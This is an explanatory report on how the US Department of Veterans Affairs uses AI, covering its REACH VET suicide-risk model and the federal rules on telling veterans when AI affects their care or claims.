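# AI at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and what veterans are told about it

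## The July 2026 report and the background to it

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides medical care to military veterans and pays them disability and other benefits. It uses artificial intelligence (AI) in both kinds of work. One program drafts clinical notes from what is said at medical appointments, and another fills in parts of the forms that staff need for certain disability claims. On 1 July 2026 Military Times, a news outlet that covers the US military and veterans, reported that VA had 367 documented uses of AI and that veterans seeking care or benefits may encounter AI without realising it.

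The number comes from VA's AI use case inventory, the list of AI uses that federal agencies must publish each year. Each entry, or use case, is a particular tool that the agency uses or plans to use for a particular purpose. VA labels 215 of the 367 use cases high-impact, the federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights, health, safety or access to services.

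*VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026) combines the inventory with replies from VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, and with interviews, naming five of the interviewees. Markus Williams, a Navy veteran, had turned down AI note-taking when a nurse asked about it, while Tim King, an Army veteran, said nobody had asked him yet. Helen Cooper, a Marine Corps veteran and retired VA nurse, and Charles Faulk, an Air Force veteran and former VA physician, both saw possible benefits in AI help with clinical notes. The fifth, Jon Retzer, is national legislative director of Disabled American Veterans. The interviews were not a survey, so they cannot show how many veterans are unaware of AI in their care, or whether Williams's experience or King's is more common.

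### What the reporting supports

The article could lead a reader to believe that VA lists hundreds of AI uses, that veterans may not know when AI is involved, and that VA does not tell them. The evidence is stronger for some of these beliefs than for others.

The list is public and has 367 entries, but the headline's claim that VA is using "hundreds of AI systems" is too strong. According to MeriTalk, a trade outlet on government technology, VA had deployed only 138 of the 367 and discontinued 72, and the rest were in pilots, development or acquisition. *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) more accurately describes the entries as 367 examples of the department "looking to onboard AI tools". Eight days before the July report, the headline of Oliverio (2026), *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*, had also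 overstated the number in use by describing all 367 as operating. The count was also about five months old by then, since VA had published the inventory at the end of January.

The article's claim that veterans *may* not know when AI is involved is modest and reasonably well supported. Some of the veterans interviewed drew no distinction between AI and other automation. Retzer pointed out that even when a clinician or claims processor makes the final decision, the veteran may learn little about how AI shaped the paperwork behind it. In its June article, Military Times had described a tool that pre-fills memoranda on toxic exposure from information already in veterans' records, and that VA had used on more than 181,000 forms. Veterans are not present when their claims are processed, so they would have little occasion to notice such a tool.

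The belief that VA does not tell veterans about its use of AI is harder to support as a general statement. Slaven told Military Times that the provider asks at the start of a visit whether the veteran wants to use Ambient AI Scribe, the note-taking tool, and explains how it works. Williams's experience fits that account. King's does not necessarily contradict it, because many clinicians may not have had the tool. *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) was still reporting plans to widen its use in September 2026. The Military Times article has much less information about other tools. Asked about disability claims, Slaven said the software in question is not AI, and Military Times printed no VA answer on whether patients learn that a clinician has used a chat tool to write about them. There may therefore be real gaps in what VA tells veterans,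 but the reporting does not show that VA tells them nothing.

The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) on 11 June. Military Times later described the review as still in progress and relied on a preliminary advisory from January. The review made three recommendations to the head of VA's health system, who agreed with two and accepted the other "in principle". The target date for all three is April 2027.

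### The department and the bodies that oversee it

VA does most of its work through two large administrations, and a veteran may deal with only one of them. (A smaller administration runs the national cemeteries.) The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs hospitals and clinics. It employs its own clinicians rather than acting as an insurer, so VA chooses much of the software those clinicians use. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Veterans Affairs FY2026 Appropriations* (2026) lists 142 VHA hospitals and 755 community-based outpatient clinics. About 9.2 million of the country's 17.6 million veterans have enrolled for VA care, and VA expected to treat about 6.8 million of them in fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The department's own *Veterans First* reports 82.7 million direct-care appointments for that year and another 68.1 million in "community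 care", which VA pays outside providers to give.

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) decides claims for disability compensation, pensions, education and other benefits. Disability compensation is by far its largest payment programme. VBA paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas's (2026) testimony to a House subcommittee. The size of a payment generally depends on a disability rating, a percentage that represents the average loss of earning capacity from an injury or illness of that severity. Many veterans then use their rating to apply for other services, such as housing or help with employment. Veterans who disagree with VA's decision can appeal. VBA processed 3.11 million compensation claims in fiscal year 2026, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

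Both administrations use the medical record. Military Times noted that clinical documentation can affect treatment and disability claims for years, and that correcting a wrong entry may take repeated appointments and more paperwork. An error in drafting a clinical note can therefore affect a claim that the veteran has not yet filed.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets AI policy for federal agencies. Its current policy is memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises it as an instruction to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI and to manage the risks of high-impact AI. In the White House announcement (2025), an official of the federal chief information officer's office blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption. The safeguards OMB requires for high-impact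 AI are called minimum practices. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, VA's version includes testing before deployment, an assessment of the tool's likely impact, continued monitoring, training for its operators, human oversight, and a way to seek remedies or appeal.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, recommends changes, and checks whether the agencies have made them. Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, reported in July 2026 that VA had carried out 28 of the 43 recommendations GAO had made since 2021 on disability compensation. In December 2023, GAO also told VA to supply information missing from the inventory, and VA did so in the 2025 edition. Some of the inventory's growth, from 40 entries in 2023 to 367, may therefore come from fuller reporting, though GAO does not say how much.

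The VA Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) is the department's internal watchdog, independent of the officials whose programmes it examines. It too works by making recommendations. For its review of chat tools, it read VA policies and internal messages and interviewed leaders in VHA and the department's technology office. The review was about patient safety, and the office did not survey patients about what they knew.

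### Automation, machine learning and generative AI

Discussing AI in benefits claims, Slaven told Military Times that automation does only "what it's programmed to do", whereas AI can find patterns in data. Whether a veteran has encountered AI can depend on this distinction.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that a person has written in advance. *AI and the Administrative State* (2025), a presentation from the Association of American Law Schools, gives the example of checking whether a veteran has wartime service. The computer compares the dates of service with the legal start and end dates of each war, which requires no judgement. VA's Automated Decision Support, the software that gathers and presents evidence for disability claims, has steps of this kind. If a claim lacks enough medical evidence for a rating, the system requests a medical examination or drafts the request, according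 to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VSO Toolkit Overview* (2022). Automation does not guarantee accuracy. Thomas cited a VA OIG finding that almost all of the automated decisions and letters it examined on service-connected death benefits had legal or procedural problems.

In machine learning, developers give software many past cases instead of writing out a rule, and a training procedure adjusts the software's calculations until its outputs match the known answers well enough. The software then estimates the answer for a new case. VA's Payment Redirect Fraud model is one example. By VA's figures, one or two in every thousand changes to veterans' direct deposit details are attempts to steal the payments. The model flags the changes most likely to be fraudulent. Because these are estimates, some flagged changes can turn out to be legitimate, so investigators review them.

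Generative AI also learns from examples, but it produces new material, such as text or images. GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2025) notes that developers often train such systems on text and images from the internet. Ambient AI Scribe is generative because it turns a conversation into a draft note. VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat are also generative. VA staff can use these general-purpose chat tools for many tasks, including clinical writing. VA leaders told the VA Office of Inspector General that the chat tools were much like a search engine. The inspectors were right to reject the comparison, because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool generates new text that can present falsehoods as fact.

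Slaven's definition of automation is fair, but Automated Decision Support only partly fits it. Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026) calls the tool "machine learning-powered". In a presentation on automation, VA explains that the part that reads incoming documents "has been trained" to cope with handwriting and the different ways people describe a medical condition, which is machine-learning terminology. A VBA official whose office handles claims automation also told GovCIO Media that it uses a large language model, the type of generative system behind chat tools, inside a "rules-based process". A claim can evidently pass through a machine-learning component before it reaches a fixed rule, so "It is automation, not AI" may be accurate about the step that orders the examination but wrong about the step that reads the file.

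### Notice, consent and a public list

Notice means telling a person that AI is or was involved in something that affects them. It can come before or after the event and does not have to offer a choice. Consent is the person's agreement, which requires notice because people cannot agree to the use of a tool they do not know about.

Agencies and clinics can ask for agreement through opt-in, where a tool stays off until the person says yes, or opt-out, where it runs unless the person objects. If a patient says nothing, perhaps because they are in pain or did not follow the explanation, the tool runs only under opt-out. Slaven's description of Ambient AI Scribe mixes the two. The provider "will ask if the veteran wants to use" the tool, which sounds like opt-in, but will also use it if the veteran "chooses not to opt out". This wording leaves it unclear what should happen when a patient gives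 no answer.

VA officials often respond to questions about AI by pointing to the person who makes the decision. Robert Orifici, VA's deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim, as U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* reported. Auditors call this arrangement a "human in the loop," meaning that the software only recommends or supplies input and a person keeps full control. Human review is a safeguard against bad outputs, but it does not inform the veteran of anything, an objection Retzer also made to Military Times.

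VA's public AI inventory also does not give individual veterans notice that AI is being used in their care. VA publishes the inventory under Executive Order 13960, a presidential order on trustworthy AI in government, according to the department's *VA Guidance Documents*. Its *Pioneering the Future*, an account of the 2024 inventory, treats documentation "as a form of accountability", and its AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), makes veterans' trust a priority and proposes to earn it through transparent governance. The inventory is very useful to journalists, auditors and members of Congress, and Military Times would have had no number to report without it. A veteran can learn from it that VA has a note-taking tool, but not whether the tool was on during a particular appointment.

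Besides the public inventory and individual conversations with veterans, VA also puts out general information about its tools. The 2022 toolkit on Automated Decision Support gives talking points to service officers, who help veterans with their claims, so that they can explain the software in general terms. King mentioned "a big email" about the note-taker. Messages like these probably reach far more veterans than the inventory does, but they describe a tool and not its use in one person's case. King knew about the email and still told Military Times, "I need to know what it really does", before agreeing to the note-taker's use.

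## 2017 to 2025: the model that scores veterans' records for suicide risk

Veterans can turn down the note-taker when someone in the room mentions it, but they get no similar chance with VA's suicide-risk model. VA launched the programme that uses the model, Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment (REACH VET), in April 2017. Each month VHA staff run the model on the medical records of about six million patients, and VA then asks clinicians to contact roughly one patient in every thousand. In Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), David Shulkin, who led VHA and then the whole department around that time, recalls that VA had been "always sort of being reactive" about suicide and had no way of deciding where to focus.

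### How the model produces a score

VA and the National Institute of Mental Health built a first version of the model using 381 variables from patients' records. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard health policy professor, helped cut the list to 61. Kessler told Government Executive that adding variables improves a model's predictions up to a point, then makes them worse.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' *REACH VET* (2018), a slide presentation, lists the 61 items. They cover demographics, past suicide attempts, diagnoses, medications, use of VHA services, and a few combinations such as "divorced and male". All of them come from the veteran's existing record, so nobody has to ask the veteran for information.

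The calculation is a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. The software multiplies each item by a fixed weight, adds up the results to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability:

*z* = −6.63 + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₁*x*₆₁

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

For most items, *x* is 1 if the item applies and 0 if it does not. The Veterans Health Administration (2017) printed the weights in a presentation that May. Being male adds 0.46 to *z*, which multiplies the odds of suicide by about 1.6. A suicide attempt in the past month appears to count under three items (attempts in the past one, six and 18 months), which together add 1.11 and roughly triple the odds. The weights do not measure causes. Homelessness, for example, has a slightly negative weight, probably because other items already account for the risk that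 comes with it.

Staff then rank the patients at each VHA facility and flag the top 0.1%. Because the cut-off is relative, every facility has flagged patients every month, and a score that gets a patient flagged at one facility may not at another. At the seven facilities GAO examined for *Veteran Suicide* (2022), the June 2021 lists ranged from 16 to 46 names.

A coordinator at each facility opens the list on an internal dashboard and alerts the clinician they judge best placed to help each veteran. The clinician reviews the veteran's care and considers additions such as a safety plan, which sets out what the veteran can do and whom to call in a crisis. The clinician then contacts the veteran and documents each step. If the model flags the veteran again in a later month, the clinician decides whether another call would help.

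The list includes patients whom clinicians would otherwise have missed. According to the Veterans Health Administration, clinicians had already identified only 30% of patients in the top 0.1% as high-risk based on clinical signs and symptoms.

### True and false alarms

Most flagged veterans do not die by suicide, and most veterans who die by suicide were not on that month's list. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, recomputed the scores for five months of 2018 and counted the suicides and attempts in the 30 days that followed. Their monthly averages work out as follows:

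| | Flagged (top 0.1%) | Not flagged | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,276 | 6,270,833 | 6,277,109 |
| Died by suicide within 30 days | 3.4 | 175.6 | 179 |
| Attempted or died by suicide within 30 days | 325 | 1,911 | 2,236 |

About one flagged patient in 1,850 died by suicide within 30 days, and 98% of the deaths were among patients the model had not flagged. Much of this is because suicide is rare. With 179 deaths a month, even a list of 6,276 patients that included everyone who died would be more than 97% false alarms.

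Calling many of the other flagged patients "false alarms" is also misleading. One flagged patient in 19 attempted or died by suicide within the 30 days, and the flagged group's suicide rate was 19 times that of other patients. Many of these veterans could benefit from a call from their clinician whether or not the prediction comes true.

A lower threshold would identify more of the patients who die by suicide, but the programme would have to reach many more people. In the Veterans Health Administration's 2017 figures, the 298,484 patients with the top 5% of scores accounted for about a fifth of suicides in the following month. VHA planned to extend the programme to this group over time. Kessler argues instead for applying a different model to recently hospitalised patients. He told Government Executive that this would find three times as many of those who die by suicide for the same money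 and effort.

### Whether the outreach helps

The main published evaluation, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), is by VA and National Institute of Mental Health staff and covers 173,313 patients. The researchers could not measure the programme's effect just by comparing flagged veterans before and after the flag, because people flagged at their worst tend to improve even without the programme.

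They therefore used a "triple differences" design. They measured how flagged veterans changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after it, and subtracted the change among patients just below the cut-off, who ranked between the top 0.3% and the top 0.1%. They then repeated the calculation for 2014 and 2015, using patients the model would have flagged if it had existed, and subtracted that result too.

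Completed outpatient appointments, for example, rose by 3.94 per flagged veteran and by 1.53 per veteran in the group just below the cutoff, a gap of 2.41. In the earlier period the gap was 2.02. The programme's estimated effect is the difference between the two gaps, 0.39 appointments per veteran, or 0.31 after adjustment for age and sex.

The other adjusted results were also mostly favourable. Flagged veterans had 0.08 fewer mental health admissions each and 0.03 fewer days with an emergency visit. Among patients without a recent safety plan, the share who received one rose by about eight percentage points. The share with a recorded suicide attempt fell by two percentage points before the adjustment and five after it, so the size of this benefit is less certain than its direction. McCarthy and colleagues point out that clinicians who are paying closer attention may record more attempts,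 which would hide some of the improvement.

The evaluation did not find fewer deaths. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans (0.28%) had died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) in the earlier period, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no association between the program and suicide or overall deaths. Their estimates ranged from a 25% higher suicide risk at 12 months to an 8% lower risk at 24 months, and each was compatible with no effect. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference at 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients, but they had fewer than 250,000 observations.

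REACH VET may still reduce deaths modestly, but nobody has demonstrated that it does. Shulkin's statement to Government Executive that research had shown the programme "saving veterans lives" goes beyond the published results. The case for the programme is that it makes care better organised and probably reduces suicide attempts.

### What clinicians tell flagged veterans

VA settled much of what it would tell veterans before federal AI policy required agencies to notify anyone. The 2017 presentation advised staff that conversations with veterans "should emphasize they are patients with complex care needs". By 2018, VA expected clinicians to give veterans information about REACH VET and tell them that VA had identified them as patients who might benefit from enhanced care. It also had a training video on how to hold the conversation. A clinician could follow either the 2017 or the 2018 slides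 without telling the veteran that the list was about suicide.

Later VA guidance was more direct. It recommended, but did not require, that clinicians tell patients the model had identified them, unless there was a clinical reason not to. VA's *VA-REACH VET Updates Install Guide* (2023) includes a ready-made medical record entry stating that the clinician informed the veteran of "being at high statistical risk for suicide and other adverse outcomes". Another entry covers cases where outreach would be clinically inappropriate.

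Clinicians have no fixed script for the conversation. Matthew Miller, VA's executive director of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that a clinician might say "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide" and then offer resources and ask for the veteran's views. The veteran would not learn from those words that software had identified the risk.

At one large VA health system early in the programme, clinicians reached out to 207 of 313 flagged veterans but recorded telling only 22 of them about their statistical risk. They may have told more without recording it. Nationally, clinicians tried to contact 86% of flagged veterans in December 2018 and reached 71% of those, according to McCarthy and colleagues. About four in ten flagged veterans that month therefore had no successful contact on record. Clinicians later tried to contact almost all flagged veterans.

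VA's procedures include no individual notice for the other 99.9% of patients. The coordinator's work starts with the monthly list, and none of the guidance above calls for telling veterans about a score below the cut-off. These patients can find only general information, in VA's publicity about the programme and its entry in the AI inventory.

The main clinical argument against telling patients that the model flagged them is that it could harm them. A patient who is already struggling might become more hopeless on hearing that a computer had linked them with suicide, or might trust their clinician less. The prediction is also hard to explain, because the vast majority of flagged patients will not die by suicide in the coming month and some have never reported suicidal thoughts.

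The argument for telling veterans why a clinician is calling is partly practical. Veterans who know the reason can correct the record or describe what has changed, and a safety plan depends on their cooperation. They may also not expect VA to use their medical data this way, and could feel deceived if they found out later.

The limited evidence suggests that the fear of harm is overstated. VA researchers in Seattle showed sample scripts to 102 veterans on a psychiatric ward. Of those who answered, 78% said they would not feel hopeless after the conversation they liked best, and only seven people said they would. The result is only a first indication, because these veterans were reacting to an imagined call and the model had not necessarily flagged any of them. Still, it supports telling most flagged veterans plainly, with room for exceptions. The high rate of false alarms is a reason to explain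 the score carefully, and a clinician can do so by saying that the program flags many people and may well be wrong about this patient.

Telling the millions of veterans below the cut-off their individual scores every month would cause worry for little benefit, and a low score could falsely reassure someone in danger. A general notice that VA scans records for suicide risk would avoid both problems.

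### The criticism over women veterans

In May 2024 The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, reported in *Veteran Suicide Prevention Algorithm Favors White Men* that the model gave extra weight to divorced and widowed men but to no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service) and intimate partner violence, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. The suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% between 2020 and 2021, four times the increase among men.

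The 2017 weights support the broader criticism, though the marital items had little effect. Being divorced and male added only 0.09 to *z*, if VA's two presentations list those items in the same order. Sex and race mattered much more. Being male added 0.46, while the race items added 0.58 for white patients and subtracted 0.12 for non-white patients. The model therefore gave a white man about three times the odds of a non-white woman whose record was otherwise the same, roughly the effect of a suicide attempt in the past month.

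Miller replied that VA had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables and left it out because it was not among "the most powerful" predictors. Being a man, and especially a white man, predicted suicide better, and divorce or the death of a spouse predicted it only for men. Men have a higher suicide rate than women, so a model that predicts deaths accurately will tend to rank them higher.

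This is a reasonable explanation of the model's design, but it does not show whether the model worked well for women. Developers chose the items that best predicted suicide across a patient population made up mostly of men. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell VA that they experienced military sexual trauma, so an item for it could matter a great deal for women and still barely improve the model's predictions overall. Joy Ilem of Disabled American Veterans told The Fuller Project that VA's own researchers had found different risk factors for men and women.

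Leaving military sexual trauma out of the model may have affected men too. I.M. Matters' *Military sexual trauma linked with later suicide attempts* (2025) describes an analysis of more than five million VA patients aged 50 and over. The incidence of suicide attempts was 12 percentage points higher among men who had experienced such trauma than among other men. The difference among women was six points.

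### Version 2.0 and the Crisis Line

VA disputed the claim of bias but revised the model. Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* reported in October 2024 that the department was adding military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence to the model. Members of Congress had also introduced a bill to require an update. In *The Year of AI*, a *Federal Practitioner* editorial, Geppert (2024) took the bill as a sign that they wanted to improve the model rather than ban it.

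VA released version 2.0 in 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, describes changes well beyond the two new risk factors. The developers used records of more than seven million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and 650 predictors, including information about the areas where veterans live. They also replaced the single formula with ensemble methods, which combine the outputs of several models. The summary reports better identification of cases and "equitable performance across demographic groups" but gives no figures.

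If those results hold up in use, version 2.0 answers much of the criticism. But the evaluations of attempts and deaths all cover the first version, so they cannot show whether the new one leads to better outcomes. Version 2.0 may also be harder to explain. Every weight in the original model could fit on one slide, but a clinician would struggle to tell a veteran how 650 predictors and several models produced a flag. By December 2025, Congress was already pressing VA to expand its use of the tool, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

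VA already uses AI in training the people who answer the Veterans Crisis Line, which veterans can reach by dialling 988 and then pressing 1. Another project, listed as pre-deployment in the inventory published in January 2026, would analyse call data "to identify imminent suicide risk" and assess how well the line's interventions work, Nextgov/FCW reported. Its title refers to "acoustic-linguistic analytics", which suggests the software would examine how callers sound as well as what they say.

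Telling veterans about AI would be harder on the Crisis Line than in REACH VET. A clinician can choose a calm moment to explain a risk score, but a recorded announcement about AI at the start of a crisis call could make a veteran hang up. Without an announcement, a caller who expects confidential help from a person would not know that software might analyse the call. VA could put a notice on the Crisis Line's website, but many callers would not see it before dialling.

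## 2024 to 2026: the federal duty to notify people, and its removal

For about four months, federal policy required agencies to tell people when certain kinds of AI affected them. The requirement came from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. OMB issued the memorandum in March 2024 and gave agencies until 1 December to adopt a set of minimum practices or stop using the AI in question. It rescinded the memorandum on 3 April 2025. The replacement, M-25-21, keeps most of the other safeguards but has no general duty to notify individuals or let them opt out.

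Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) reported that VA had more of the AI covered by the minimum practices than all other agencies combined. The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest inventory in 2024, with 271 uses, but only four were in the covered categories. A VA spokesperson told Nextgov that many of VA's uses were medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared and that had gone through the same testing as devices in other hospitals.

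### What the 2024 memorandum required

M-24-10 applied its minimum practices to two overlapping categories of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation, with a significant effect on civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to services such as health care. It was "safety-impacting" if its output led to an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect, among other things, people's lives or well-being.

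OMB also listed purposes it presumed to fall into each category. Both lists included diagnosing patients, assessing suicide risk and flagging patients for interventions, so REACH VET was in both categories unless VA's chief AI officer documented why it should not be. The rights list also included deciding who is eligible for government services and detecting benefit fraud.

For AI in either category, agencies had to describe the tool in plain language in the public inventory. They also had to give "reasonable and timely notice" to people who interacted with a service that relied on the AI and were likely to be affected by it. Where feasible, they had to give this notice before the AI took an action with a significant impact on the person.

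Agencies also had to notify a specific person when the use of rights-impacting AI resulted in an adverse decision or action about them. OMB's examples were denying benefits and deeming a transaction fraudulent. The notice had to explain how to contact the agency and, where applicable, how to appeal. Agencies could delay the notice when giving it immediately would be inappropriate, such as during a law enforcement investigation.

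Agencies also had to offer a convenient way to opt out of rights-impacting AI in favour of a human alternative, "where practicable". The requirement did not cover AI used solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents or to conduct a criminal investigation. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or offering it would cause the agency undue hardship.

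The chief AI officer could also waive any of the other practices if a written risk assessment of the particular tool concluded that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. Intelligence agencies were exempt from all of the minimum practices.

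These terms would have covered some of veterans' encounters with AI but not others. If VA had rejected a veteran's genuine change of bank details because its fraud model flagged the change, VA would probably have had to notify the veteran. The veteran could not have opted out of the model, because the right to opt out had an exception for fraud. A patient flagged for suicide prevention is offered help, which is hard to call an adverse decision, but the broader duty to notify people likely to be affected may well have applied.

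It is less clear whether the duty to notify covered disability claims. If an employee decides every claim, as VA maintains, the software's output might not be a principal basis for the decision, and VA might not have had to notify the veteran or offer an opt-out.

VA's plan for complying with the memorandum was mostly about internal review. Charles Worthington, VA's chief AI officer, set it out in *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024). Staff responsible for an AI tool would submit a short form and then a longer questionnaire. If the tool affected safety or rights, they would complete another questionnaire so that reviewers could check the tool against the minimum practices. VA would try to fix any tool that fell short. If it could not, it would seek an extension, grant a waiver or stop using the tool, if necessary by blocking its connection to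 VA's network.

VA had issued no waivers when it published the plan in September 2024. The plan's section on the minimum practices contained no procedure for notifying veterans or handling opt-outs. VA could have developed one later but would have had only a few months to use it before OMB withdrew the requirement.

### What OMB kept and dropped

In March 2025 a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to OMB, asking it to preserve both the plain-language inventories and the notice to "negatively affected individuals". OMB kept the inventories. Its director, Russell Vought, issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the following month. It replaced the two earlier categories with one, high-impact AI, and set seven minimum practices for agencies:

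1. Test the AI before deploying it and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the AI's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer who did not help develop the AI must check the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the AI for poor performance and harmful effects, with periodic human review where feasible.
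4. Train the people who operate it to interpret its output and manage the risks.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe to limit serious harm.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate.

The table compares these with the 2024 requirements.

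| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight | Required | Kept, with less detail |
| Public inventory | Plain-language entries, to serve as public notice | Kept, but no longer described as notice |
| Notice to people using a service that relies on AI | Required if the AI was likely to affect them | Dropped |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
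| Opt-out in favour of a human | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Kept for all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
| Public consultation | Agencies had to consult affected communities about rights-impacting AI | Changed to an option to submit feedback |

M-25-21 mentions notice to individuals only in its rules for pilots. An agency can run a small, short pilot without meeting all the minimum practices, but it should, "when possible," let people who may interact with the AI opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision. This expectation ends with the pilot, so a veteran could receive notice of a tool while VA is trying it out but none after VA deploys it widely.

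OMB also narrowed the presumption that certain uses of AI need safeguards. In 2024, the presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. Under M-25-21, it covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for the agency's decision or action. Agencies can therefore more easily exclude a tool that shapes the evidence before a person decides. VA had not classified its chat tools as high-impact. When VA OIG reviewed them in 2026, it cited M-25-21's requirement that agencies identify high-impact AI.

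Vought called for "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy AI but did not explain why notice was unnecessary. There is a reasonable case against notifying everyone about every AI tool, because a hospital may use so many that patients would stop reading the notices. Some tools are also uncontroversial. Few patients would want to refuse AI-assisted colonoscopy, which the Department of Veterans Affairs reports increased the odds of finding adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, by 21%. This case is weaker for the duty to notify people after an adverse decision, which was already much narrower and which OMB also dropped.

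### How VA's AI chief read the new memorandum

Internal VA emails released under a freedom of information request show that Worthington welcomed the change. On 4 April 2025, the day after OMB issued M-25-21, Worthington told colleagues that the new memo retained "many of the same requirements as the old memo (but slimmed down)" and that VA should continue its existing work, but faster.

On 10 April, Worthington wrote in *Seeking your concurrence on AI message to agency AI leaders* (2025) that the new policy and a companion memorandum on buying AI would streamline VA's requirements "quite a bit". A follow-up on 22 April described the message as "aggressive in seizing AI opportunity" while putting "common sense safeguards" in place for the most sensitive areas, such as benefit decisions and health care.

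"Slimmed down" is a fair summary of the rules on testing, oversight and monitoring, but it is less accurate for notice and opt-outs, which OMB had removed almost entirely. The three emails do not mention the changes to notice or opt-outs, although VA redacted parts of the correspondence.

A VA AI leader later told the department's inspectors that VA had taken the policy as a directive to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", according to U.S. Medicine. OMB had used similar wording, telling agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risks. Local officials may know a tool and its patients better than headquarters does, but without a common rule on notice, hospitals could tell veterans different things about the same tool.

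### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had 365 days to document that their high-impact AI met the minimum practices. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) confirmed the deadline as 3 April 2026. An agency had to safely discontinue any high-impact use that did not comply, unless it had waived the relevant practice. From April 2025 until that deadline, the old practices no longer applied and the new ones were not yet due.

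VA published its inventory in January, two months before the deadline, so those entries cannot show whether VA met it. OMB told agencies to update their inventories as appropriate to reflect compliance. For deployed high-impact AI, OMB's questionnaire has questions about testing, monitoring, training and whether there is an established appeal process. It has none about whether the agency tells people about the AI or lets them opt out, so even a complete entry may not give veterans that information.

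Agencies also had until 30 September 2025 to publish a plan for complying with M-25-21. Around that time, the trade outlet FedScoop could find neither a compliance plan nor an AI strategy for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies. Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, lists a VA compliance plan with the date 7 January 2026. It lists the same date for VA's AI strategy, which was online by early October 2025, so VA may not have published the plan on that date.

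In the strategy, the Department of Veterans Affairs promised to implement M-25-21 in full, ensure that 100% of its high-impact uses met the new standards, and keep a comprehensive public inventory. It did not commit to telling individual veterans when AI affects their care or claims.

It is unclear whether VA has waived any of the minimum practices under M-25-21. Its chief AI officer can still waive them on the same general grounds as in 2024. Agencies had to publish summaries of their waivers by 3 April 2026, or state that they had none. They also have to publish "determinations", decisions that a use on OMB's presumed high-impact list does not meet the definition of high-impact. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) declares no determinations or waivers as of November 2025, but it covers only the inspector general's office, which reports separately from the rest of VA.

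### Appealing a decision without knowing about the AI

M-25-21 keeps the right to human review of AI-enabled decisions, but a person who does not know that AI was used may not know to ask for a review on that ground. M-24-10 put information about appeals in the notice itself. Under the current policy, an agency can have an appeal process that covers AI errors without telling people that AI may have caused an error in their case.

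Veterans can challenge VA's decisions whatever tools its staff used. A veteran who disagrees with a disability decision can submit new evidence, ask for a more senior reviewer or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The veteran needs to show that the decision was wrong, but doesn't have to show that software caused the error. Vought explicitly allows agencies to use existing appeal processes for decisions made with AI, so veterans don't have to work out which process to use.

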